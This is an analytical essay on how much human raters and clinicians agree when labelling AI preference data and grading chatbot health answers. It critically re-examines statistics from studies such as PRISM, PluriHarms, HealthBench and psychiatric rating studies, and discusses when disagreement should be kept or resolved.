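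Participants repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59%), so the researchers used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model. It is plausible that strong preferences are more stable, but a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six if both kinds were equally stable. OpenAI's work on summaries also provides evidence against discarding weak preferences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, low-confidence labels were less useful than others, but the reward model was still more accurate with them than without them.

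### Similar prompts and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels may not express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion on, and gave different answers when asked again months later. They looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings of harmful requests.

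An audit of PRISM searched for cases in which one person had given similar items scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But many of the cases were not real inconsistencies. Of the 135 cases with identical prompts, 70 had different answers, which a person can reasonably score differently.

After removing these and a few others, Ghafouri and colleagues were left with 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. They classified 25 as having no real preference, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a simple fact about which nobody would have strong views. The 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers chose them for their large differences in score. To estimate a retest rate, they would also have needed to count every repeated item that received similar scores.

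In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. No requests were repeated, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that they considered equivalent. On these pairs, 71% of scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

Questions with similar wording can still differ in meaning. In one pair, both are about how to override a nuclear reactor's controls. The first version, which includes "ignoring alarms", received an average score of 80. The second, which mentions maximising power and suppressing automatic shutdown, received 65. One person gave them 100 and 0, which is hard to defend, but the difference in the averages suggests that many people saw the first version as more dangerous. By contrast, only 5% of people gave very different scores to two harmless questions about executives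 at Goldman Sachs.

The paper's most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the harm prompts. This result uses yet another definition of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied within random groups of prompts. They treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

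This measure can penalise careful raters. Suppose five prompts are about drugs and five are about privacy, and each group ranges from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives every drug prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 gets a ratio of 0 and looks perfectly consistent, because the scores don't vary within either theme. A rater who gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in each group, in line with the danger, gets a ratio of about 1, even if they would repeat every score exactly a week later. The problem is realistic because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with a wide range of harm levels.

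The paper also doesn't explain how the 18.6% was calculated. In its appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Using only the half of raters with lower ratios changed the verdict on 17 prompts, which is 11.3% of 150. Using only the other half changed it on 11. Adding the two gives a figure close to 18.6%, and so does assuming that the simulation covered only about 91 prompts.

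Either way, the choice of raters affected the verdict. Raters with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the group stricter. If the others had stable but more permissive views, the filter removed a legitimate opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such filtering improves a reward model. OpenAI found that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help.

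### Biases that raters share

A bias that all raters share increases their agreement, so researchers have to look for it in other ways, such as checking whether scores follow some feature of the answers, like length. The correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness score was 0.20 in the first HelpSteer dataset and 0.08 in HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that length had little influence on HelpSteer2's raters.

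A weak correlation could also mean that raters have opposite preferences about length. If half of all raters always preferred the longer answer and half the shorter one, length would decide every choice, but the correlation would be zero. That would fit the finding that length was a possible cause of about two fifths of the split pairs. A strong correlation would not prove bias either, because a longer answer can be more useful. A better test would be to add sentences that contain no new information to one copy of an answer and see whether raters preferred the longer copy.

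There is less evidence on flattery and confidence. Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference wrote reasons for their choices, but these are unlikely to reveal flattery, because few people would write that they chose an answer because it flattered them, and they may not have noticed. Raters in HelpSteer2 scored five qualities, but confidence wasn't one of them. Developers could measure the effect of confidence by writing hesitant and confident versions of a wrong answer and comparing how often each beats a correct answer.

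In HelpSteer2-Preference, answer order had at most a small effect on which answer raters preferred. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether raters favoured the answer they had read last or stronger models had written more of the second answers. Randomising the order for each rater would have shown which explanation was right.

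### Working out each rater's rules

Labels alone can still reveal some patterns in how a person judges. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a simple model of each rater's idea of what is unsafe. They used a language model to compile a list of 483 concepts, such as ammunition. Software then marked the concepts in each text, usually about ten. For each rater, they fitted either a set of weights or a set of rules that predicts "unsafe" when certain concepts appear and "safe" otherwise.

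One rater might label nearly every text that mentions a weapon as unsafe, while another does so only if the text also contains instructions. Comparing their rules would reveal this difference, whereas a kappa would show only that they disagree. The method can also show that a rater has misunderstood the task. If a rater was told to judge only the model's answer but their labels depend on what the user asked, the developer can explain the task again.

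The models predicted AI raters' labels with more than 80% accuracy. Oesterling and colleagues also applied them to safety ratings by people and found that demographic groups differed systematically in their priorities. But such differences may account for only a small part of the disagreement. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm scores, and about 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits.

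An inferred rule describes what a rater does but not why. A person who marks every mention of a weapon as unsafe may have strong views about weapons or may have misread the instructions. Asking the person may not reveal which, because, as Oesterling and colleagues warn, people often can't accurately report how they made a decision. It may be more reliable to clarify the instructions and have the same person relabel some of the texts. If the labels change, the original wording was probably the cause.

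Random slips are easier to measure because they only require repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. So few repeats give only a rough estimate for each rater. Someone who gives the same label both times on 16 of 20 repeated items could have a true retest agreement anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Even this rough estimate can catch someone clicking at random, and pooling the repeats from all raters would give a much better estimate of how much of the dataset's disagreement comes from slips.

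## Clinicians grading AI answers

Most of the raters in those audits were contractors or members of the public, so a developer might hope that experts would agree more. Several teams have asked doctors to grade chatbots' answers to health questions. These doctors have no patient to examine and, like other preference raters, must judge a piece of writing.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not contain.

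Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. A rubric might give 8 points for asking the baby's age, 5 for explaining when to go to hospital, and −7 for recommending aspirin. An answer that asks the age but recommends aspirin earns 1 of 13 possible points.

A language model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 "consensus criteria", which recur across many conversations and cover matters such as emergency referrals. OpenAI says two or more physicians validated this part of the test.

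Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement between physicians on these criteria ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians. This is hard to reconcile with their report that physicians gave conflicting labels in only 22.5% of cases. The range probably refers to macro F1, which for two raters is the average of their agreement on positives and their agreement on negatives. Cicchetti and Feinstein wanted researchers to report those two figures separately. Physicians labelled 77% of criteria as met. If two of them agree on 78% of cases, their agreement is 0.86 on "met" and 0.52 on "not met", so macro F1 is 0.69. Random labels with the same frequencies would score 0.50. Kappa for the same two physicians would be about 0.38.

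*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the physicians' gradings. Macro F1 was 0.681 between physicians and 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians. GPT-4.1 could have scored higher without judging better than a physician. If 84% of physicians would give a label, a grader that always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen physician 84% of the time, while two randomly chosen physicians will match each other 73% of the time.

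### Is there a ceiling on agreement?

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, treating each criterion applied to one answer as a case, for a total of 29,511 cases. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in the labels, and differences between physicians explained 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of split cases changed by only 0.06 percentage points. But a physician can be strict about one criterion and lenient about another. This variation accounted for about half of the 15.8%, roughly three times as much as general strictness. Wording individual criteria more clearly might help more than choosing different physicians.

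They also tried to predict which cases the physicians would disagree on, using the answer's length, the criterion's wording and numerical representations of the text. The best prediction had an AUC of 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. They conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural, meaning that better rubrics or case selection will not raise agreement much.

The 81.8% is weaker support for that conclusion than it looks, because much of it reflects differences between the answers rather than disagreement among physicians. The statistical model had no term for the answer being graded, so even if every physician agreed that one answer met a criterion and another did not, the difference would still count as unexplained.

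By a rough calculation, disagreement between physicians makes up about 61% of the variance in their labels. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two raters disagree, so 22% disagreement gives 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. The other 39% comes from differences between cases that physicians agree about. The criteria explain 16 of those 39 percentage points. The remaining 23 points, more than a quarter of the variance the criteria leave unexplained, reflect agreement that some answers are better than others.

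Another problem is that 94.1% of cases had only two raters, which is too few to distinguish occasional mistakes from divided opinion. If every physician had a 12.6% chance of mislabelling any case, two physicians would disagree on 22% of cases, and a majority vote of five would be wrong on fewer than 2%. Two physicians would also disagree on 22% of cases if physicians all agreed on 56% and were evenly divided on the other 44%, but extra votes would not settle the divided cases. Five physicians per case would distinguish these possibilities, because three-to-two splits would occur on 12% of cases if everyone made occasional mistakes and on 28% if opinion was evenly divided on some cases.

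Nobody asked the physicians to discuss their disagreements either. A disagreement that is hard to predict from the text may still be easy to resolve, as when one retina specialist points out a red dot that the others missed. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency with their own earlier judgments might account for 20% to 40% of the unexplained part. They base this on a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Taking a vote could reduce the part that comes from this inconsistency.

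### Missing information

Their most useful result concerns users' questions. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some lacked information or were ambiguously worded, so a follow-up question could have helped. Others were uncertain only because medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
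|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. True medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, although the confidence interval includes increases in the odds of up to a quarter. This makes sense, because physicians who know the evidence is unclear can agree that an answer should include that caveat. But if a user does not mention their age, one physician may imagine a healthy student and another a frail pensioner, and they will want different answers.

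The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in grading criteria. Answers to incomplete questions may have been graded on different criteria, such as whether the model asked for the right details. The tags also explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. A better test would add the missing details to a random half of the questions and have physicians grade answers to both versions.

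Preference raters have the same difficulty when they judge answers to other people's prompts. A developer could let them flag a missing detail that would change their choice. If two raters chose different answers because they made different assumptions about the user, the developer could add the missing detail to the prompt, or leave the prompt unchanged and use it to train the model to ask for that detail.

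### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement in psychiatry. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected answers to each from four models, including GPT-5. Three psychiatrists practised using the rubric together for 90 minutes. Each then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

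The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI's role. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise these figures to only 0.56 and 0.22.

The psychiatrists disagreed widely on the most dangerous subjects. A psychiatrist's score differed from the average of the three by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects, but hallucinations ranked marginally higher in their results, also at 0.60. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

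Interviews after the scoring suggested that the psychiatrists had different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if the user closed the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot does not have access to, and wanted chatbots to remind users that they were AI and not professionals.

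The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries mostly reflects different scoring thresholds. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored 4. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues interpret to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can be negative without any such pattern. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither would have ranked any answer above another.

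The rubric probably contributed to the disagreement. An answer scored 2 if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 required both a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when needed. An answer that sensibly recommended a doctor but didn't mention that it came from an AI fit neither description. Psychiatrist A accepted such answers, while C wanted the explicit reminder. Two yes-or-no questions, one about the reminder and one about the referral, might have produced nearly perfect agreement. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about how much a missing reminder matters, and whether that disagreement should be resolved is a separate question.

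Another problem is that Jafari and colleagues read the harm scores in the opposite direction from their published rubric. They treat high scores as a sign of greater danger and conclude that C found the answers both the most harmful and the least helpful, but in the rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. By that rubric, C considered the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did, which does not fit the description of C as the strictest judge overall.

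### What three raters can show

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which is fair because it shows that three qualified psychiatrists can practise with the same rubric and still apply very different standards. Scoring more answers would measure these three psychiatrists' standards more precisely, but would not show how often other psychiatrists differ as much.

The link between outlooks and scores is less certain. Each outlook belonged to one person, and the three also differed in specialty and experience (4 to 13 years). The interviewers were trying to explain the disagreements in the scores, and people can give a coherent reason for a habit after the fact. No psychiatrist scored an answer twice, so the study can't show how stable the scores were. To test whether outlook matters, researchers could ask several psychiatrists with each outlook to state it before scoring,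 then check whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other than with the rest.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help. They argue that longer discussion might produce conformity, and that a psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy to reach agreement. They may be right about the reminder that C wanted. But the psychiatrists never discussed the answers they disagreed on, so we can't tell from the study how many disagreements came from the rubric's wording or from something one of them had overlooked.

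### Yes-or-no questions about psychosis

Clinicians can also help by writing criteria for other people to apply. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with three clinical psychologists, one of them a co-author, and two psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about chatbots' answers to people with delusions or hallucinations. The questions include whether the answer validates the delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help.

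The researchers tried the questions on three sample messages and rewrote those that produced poor agreement. Two raters then independently answered all seven questions about each of 64 answers from four models, making 448 judgments each. The kappa between the two raters was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by reviewing them together.

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) provides an intermediate case. Two licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy scored AI therapists in simulated conversations, using an established scale for human therapists. Their agreement varied by skill. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for setting homework, but only 0.23 for guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions.

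| | Jafari and colleagues | Huang, Chbeir and colleagues | Reese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists | Two licensed therapists | Two people without clinical training |
| Subject | Many mental health problems | Therapy sessions | Psychosis only |
| Labels | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | Eleven scores from 0 to 6 | Seven yes-or-no answers |
| Agreement | Intraclass correlation 0.09–0.30 | Alpha 0.23–0.72 | Kappa 0.80, all questions together |

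The coefficients are not directly comparable, but the differences in design may explain why the psychosis raters agreed so well. They mostly judged whether something was present. Seeing whether an answer recommends a doctor is easier than deciding whether to rate its empathy 3 or 4.

The questions also settled several clinical judgments in advance. Any advice other than a referral counted against an answer, so the raters did not have to decide whether the advice was good. Encouraging the user to continue the conversation also counted against an answer. Psychiatrist B, who worried about users closing the chat, might have objected to that rule, but a rater who disagreed could still apply it. Clinical training may have made agreement harder by giving raters their own reasons to depart from the rules.

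Graders can agree closely and still be applying the wrong rules. On one question, an answer loses marks if it challenges or questions a delusion. Yet Reese and colleagues also cite guidelines recommending that clinicians encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and offer them other explanations. An answer that did this gently might follow the guidelines and still lose marks.

The kappa of 0.80 may also overstate the raters' agreement, because it pools seven different questions. Suppose the right answer is usually yes for half the questions and usually no for the other half. Two raters who answer "yes" at random 90% of the time on the first half and 10% of the time on the second will have a kappa of 0 on each question but 0.64 overall. They would know which questions usually get a yes, but they wouldn't be distinguishing one chatbot answer from another. The psychosis raters surely did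 better, but separate figures for each question would show by how much.

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues left guided discovery and one other skill out of the scores that rewarded their model, because the two therapists had not agreed well enough on them. This keeps unreliable labels out of training, but the model then gets no direct reward for a skill that therapists value and find hard to score.

### Adjudicating the rubric

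OpenAI put more physician review into HealthBench Professional, which it released in April 2026 to test answers to clinicians' own questions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that its 525 cases came from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), teaching slides about OpenAI's paper, three or more physicians adjudicated each case in three phases: authorship, independent review and final adjudication.

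This differs from the retinal panels, whose members all graded a photograph before seeing each other's grades. A physician who reviews a finished rubric can spot a wrong criterion but may not notice what its author left out. OpenAI could test how much the scores depend on the rubric's author by having a second group write rubrics for a sample of the same conversations and comparing the two sets of scores.

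Some criteria can also be checked against outside evidence. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model, with manual checks, to compare 1,135 HealthBench Professional criteria with medical guidelines. Of the 985 that concerned clinical matters, the guidelines supported 881 (89%), contradicted 28, and did not mention 67. For the remaining nine, the guidelines noted a lack of consensus or evidence. Guidelines are themselves partly expert opinion, so a contradiction does not prove that the physicians were wrong, but those 28 criteria would be a good place to start another review.

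In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists wrote the criteria and linked every medical claim to a source, three other clinicians audited the evidence, and two independent reviewers resolved disputes. Clinicians with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion could not take part in the final decision on it.

Graders can still disagree about whether an answer meets an adjudicated rubric. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 62.7% on HealthBench Professional when GPT-5.4 graded it and 65.9% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. That 3.2-point gap is nearly as large as the 3.7-point lead they report over OpenAI's best system. They work for the company that makes the system, but the effect of changing the grader does not depend on whose system is better.

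The scores also don't describe everyday performance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases came from deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and that OpenAI made difficult cases 3.5 times as common as they had been. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7%, compared with 59.0% for OpenAI's best system. The physicians may have lost some points for real omissions and others for details that the rubric's author and reviewers wanted but that another competent physician would reasonably leave out.

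OpenAI also collects so many physicians' judgments that giving them all this much review would be very expensive. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, over 1,300 times the number of cases in HealthBench Professional, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria for evaluating models. Krause and colleagues faced a similar imbalance and adjudicated only their tuning and test photographs.

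## Which preference judgments have a right answer

A developer who can adjudicate only some preference labels should start with those that can be wrong. A diagnosis can be wrong because it is a claim about the patient. If three specialists agree that a biopsy shows no cancer but the patient has cancer, all three are wrong. A preference, however, may be a claim only about the rater. If someone prefers a rhyming poem to an unrhymed one, nothing learned later about the poems could prove them wrong.

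Diagnoses and preference labels can both depend on facts and on human judgment. Some diagnoses depend on a threshold that a committee chose. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, and millions of people acquired a diagnosis although their blood pressure had not changed. Evidence can show how the risk of a stroke rises with blood pressure, but a committee still has to choose how much risk warrants a diagnosis. Many preference labels also depend on facts. For example, a rater who prefers an answer because it gives the right dose of a drug is making a factual claim about the dose.

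Preference judgments fall roughly into five kinds. The examples in the table are invented, except for the parent's request, which comes from a dataset that Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoVal*. In the savings example, the developer's policy forbids recommending specific investments.

| Kind of judgment | Prompt | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge? | "Three weeks", stated confidently | "About a week, I think" |
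| Following the user's instruction | Summarise this report in under 50 words | A lively summary of 80 words | A dull summary of 45 words |
| Compliance with a written policy | Where should I put my savings? | Suggests a fund that tracks the whole stock market | Explains the options without suggesting one |
| Taste | Write four lines about autumn | Rhymes | Doesn't rhyme |
| Contested values | A parent wants help telling a child about "our beliefs on being gay" | Helps the parent explain whatever the family believes | Also says that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as any others |

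Many real pairs mix several kinds, so a developer may need to ask about each one separately.

### Facts and instructions

A boiled egg keeps for about a week, which anyone can look up. If raters disagree about this, at least one of them is wrong. The best remedy is to check the fact and overrule the raters if necessary. Discussion helps mainly because a rater may have a source.

A vote is a weaker substitute. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares ordinary people's ratings of how true various statements are with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The crowd's median rating rose with the fact-checkers' verdict, so the ratings were informative on average. The crowd could still be wrong about a particular statement, and three raters who all trust a confident tone will vote for the three-week egg answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking or expert labels to counter this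 bias towards confident answers.

If a user asks for a summary of fewer than 50 words, whether a response meets that limit is also a matter of fact, and software can check it. Raters who prefer a summary that is too long have either missed the limit or decided that the user wouldn't mind. Only the user can say whether they would mind, so asking them is the closest thing to external verification.

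If a request has two reasonable readings, raters may disagree without making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A vote would choose one date. Raters who discussed the question might realise that a good answer should give both, even if neither of the answers they are comparing does.

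Experts can also be worse than other people at following instructions. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked raters which medical relation a sentence expressed. One sentence mentioned a physician who had identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled it as saying that haemophilia causes the joint disease, because they knew it does, while ordinary raters noticed that the sentence doesn't say so.

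Across 12 relations, the crowd was right 81% of the time and the experts 79%. Aroyo and Welty take this as evidence against the belief that experts are better. But the near-tie depends on one loosely defined relation, "associated with", on which the crowd scored 87% and the experts 31%. On a simple average of the other 11 relations, the crowd scored 80% and the experts 84%.

### Written policies

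The right label in the savings example depends on whether a fund that tracks the whole market counts as a "specific investment". Raters can check their labels against the policy, but the policy may not contain the answer. Röttger and colleagues call disagreement under a written standard "a call to action". In this case, the developer should clarify the policy before asking for new labels. A vote or a second look can then catch the remaining mistakes.

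The amount of detail in a standard strongly affects how much raters agree. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. People who gave their own opinion agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. Those with detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15, no better than that of the group with no standard. A one-line policy on investments would probably also leave raters relying on their own opinions.

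Aroyo and Welty object that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels. They cite guidelines under which a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital had to count as placing her in the capital. The objection is good when labels are meant to record what a sentence means, because guidelines can't change that. It is weaker when labels apply a company's policy, because the company decides which labels are correct.

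Another weakness is that most projects don't record which guideline a rater relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing that guideline with each label. If one rater cites the ban on recommending investments and another cites a rule about answering questions directly, the developer learns that the two rules conflict.

The way a developer asks about the policy can also change the result. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used an invented dress code, school meal policy, pet code and set of rules for online comments, with 2,000 pictures or texts for each. For each item, 20 people said whether it broke the rule, and another 20 said only whether it had the features the rule forbade, such as a dog being large. The researchers then counted any forbidden feature as a violation.

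People who directly judged whether items broke the rule found fewer violations than people who labeled only the items' features. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 forbidden features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present. Telling the feature labelers what setting the features were for did not remove the difference.

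A developer who asks raters whether an answer names an investment, and treats every yes as a violation, may therefore train a stricter model than a developer who asks them to apply the policy. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgments as the ones a model should reproduce. That is reasonable if the aim is to imitate human judges, but the experiment can't show that the judges were right to be lenient. Some may have excused dogs that the code was meant to exclude, and only the person who wrote the code could say whether they did.

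### Taste

No outside evidence can show which of two autumn poems a rater should prefer. A later choice by the same rater can show whether the preference is stable, but not whether it is correct. Discussion between raters is useful only if someone missed something, such as a line that doesn't make sense. A vote estimates which poem is more popular, which is worth knowing if the model has to choose one style by default. The data should still record how the votes split, so that a later model can learn that opinions differ.

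*Beyond Correctness* (2025) isolates this kind of judgment with 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, chosen so that grammar, factual accuracy and length don't decide the choice. Each pair still has a preferred text, and the benchmark scores reward models on whether they pick it. A high score shows that a model can predict a common taste, but a person who prefers the other text isn't wrong.

But a split is worth keeping only if the labels express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the paper that audited the PRISM ratings, recommend different treatment for different responses:

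- If people have no opinion, as with a routine greeting, the developer should drop their labels or give them less weight.
- If people form an opinion on the spot, the developer should improve the way it asks and interpret the labels cautiously. Someone who picks the rhyming poem in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. But if that person mostly picks whichever poem comes first, a model shouldn't learn from the choice.
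- If people understand the question differently, the developer should fix the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.
- If people have genuine preferences, the developer should use them and represent the differences.

Retesting can help identify the first two groups. But a misunderstanding can be as stable as a real preference, so the developer also has to ask raters what they thought the question meant.

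### Contested values

Two people can agree on every fact about the parent's request and still prefer different answers because they hold different moral or religious beliefs. The part of their disagreement that comes from those beliefs can't be verified externally, and a vote measures how popular the beliefs are in one group of raters.

For CoVal, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. They ranked four answers to each prompt and rated criteria for a good answer, and they could add criteria of their own. Hitzig and colleagues released two sets of criteria. The full set has about 15 per prompt, including some that contradict each other. The core set has up to four highly rated criteria that are supposed to be compatible.

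For the parent's request, one core criterion is a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. Another is that the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would defend that moral position, but a parent whose religion teaches otherwise would not call it neutral. Reducing the criteria to four therefore meant taking a side. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects participants' dominant views.

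In a follow-up study, both sets of criteria matched the crowd's average ranking of new answers on about three quarters of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that pruning lost little, because averaging had already removed most of the influence of minority views. Criteria that represented those views were therefore unlikely to improve the prediction.

A developer should keep the split in the data and state in a written policy how the model will behave. Discussion can still help if its purpose is to find an answer that more people can accept. One answer in CoVal begins by asking the parent to describe the family's beliefs, which might satisfy people who would never agree about those beliefs.

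### The case for keeping disagreement

Several researchers think that labelling projects are too quick to resolve disagreements. Aroyo and Welty go furthest, writing that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. In their project, disagreement helped show which sentences were unclear. Raters all agreed that one sentence, which called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, said that antibiotics treat typhus. They disagreed about another, which said that people fought typhus-carrying insects with DDT when antibiotics were scarce. A majority label would have hidden this difference.

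That is a good reason to keep the individual labels, but it doesn't show that truth is relative. Agreement between readers is good evidence of what a sentence expresses, because that depends on how people read it. But whether antibiotics cure typhus doesn't depend on readers. Aroyo and Welty also report their raters' accuracy, which makes sense only if some labels were correct.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two versions of perspectivism. In the weak version, a project collects many opinions and combines them into one label by voting or discussion. By this definition, the retina specialists who adjudicated photographs were already practising weak perspectivism. In the strong version, the project keeps every label during training or testing.

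Basile and colleagues extend the idea to medicine, noting that agreement on grading slides of ovarian cancer was low in one study, with a kappa of 0.25. They place judgments on a spectrum from subjective to objective, with low agreement towards the subjective end. But agreement is a poor way to tell whether a judgment has a right answer. It is better to ask whether any evidence could show that a rater was wrong. Pathologists can disagree about a diagnosis that a later test would settle, and nearly everyone may prefer the same poem even though no evidence could show that the others are wrong.

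They acknowledge that strong perspectivism requires more raters and special training methods, and that it leaves no single standard for testing a model. For choices between two options, they recommend at least 12 raters so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. Under the usual two-sided 5% test, at least 10 of the 12 must agree. Five raters can't produce a significant majority even if they all agree, so the three to five labels per pair in a typical preference dataset are weak evidence of how a wider population would divide on that pair.

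Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that some agreement between raters is artificial. Their review of 346 papers describes clients rejecting work that departs from instructions, which teaches raters to guess what the client wants. High agreement may then show only that raters guessed well. About half of the papers came from two conferences that often examine raters' working conditions, and the review doesn't estimate how common the problem is. The risk is still a reason to pay raters the same whether or not they agree with the majority.

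One study in the review found that students saw less aggression in tweets from Chicago than members of the community did. The community members may have understood the slang better, which is a difference in knowledge, or worried more about missing a threat, which is a difference in values. A project that asked for reasons could correct the students' misunderstandings and record any disagreement that remained. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) also distinguishes disagreements that should be fixed from those that should be recorded.

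Röttger and colleagues argue that the right approach depends on what the data is for. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs to record all of them, while a company moderating posts needs a model that applies one policy. A chatbot also has to give some answer to the question about savings, so its developer can legitimately choose a policy and train the model to follow it. That doesn't justify deleting the evidence that people disagreed, because the developer can train on the policy and still publish the individual labels.

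### Does choosing a winner hide good answers?

Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner hides other answers that most people find acceptable. In their study, 20 Malaysians judged whether AI answers to questions about subjects such as religion, language and work were acceptable. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, all judged by three participants. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants.

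For a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice about it, and two also accepted an answer that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not a personal insult. Choosing only the most accepted answer would discard the explanation.

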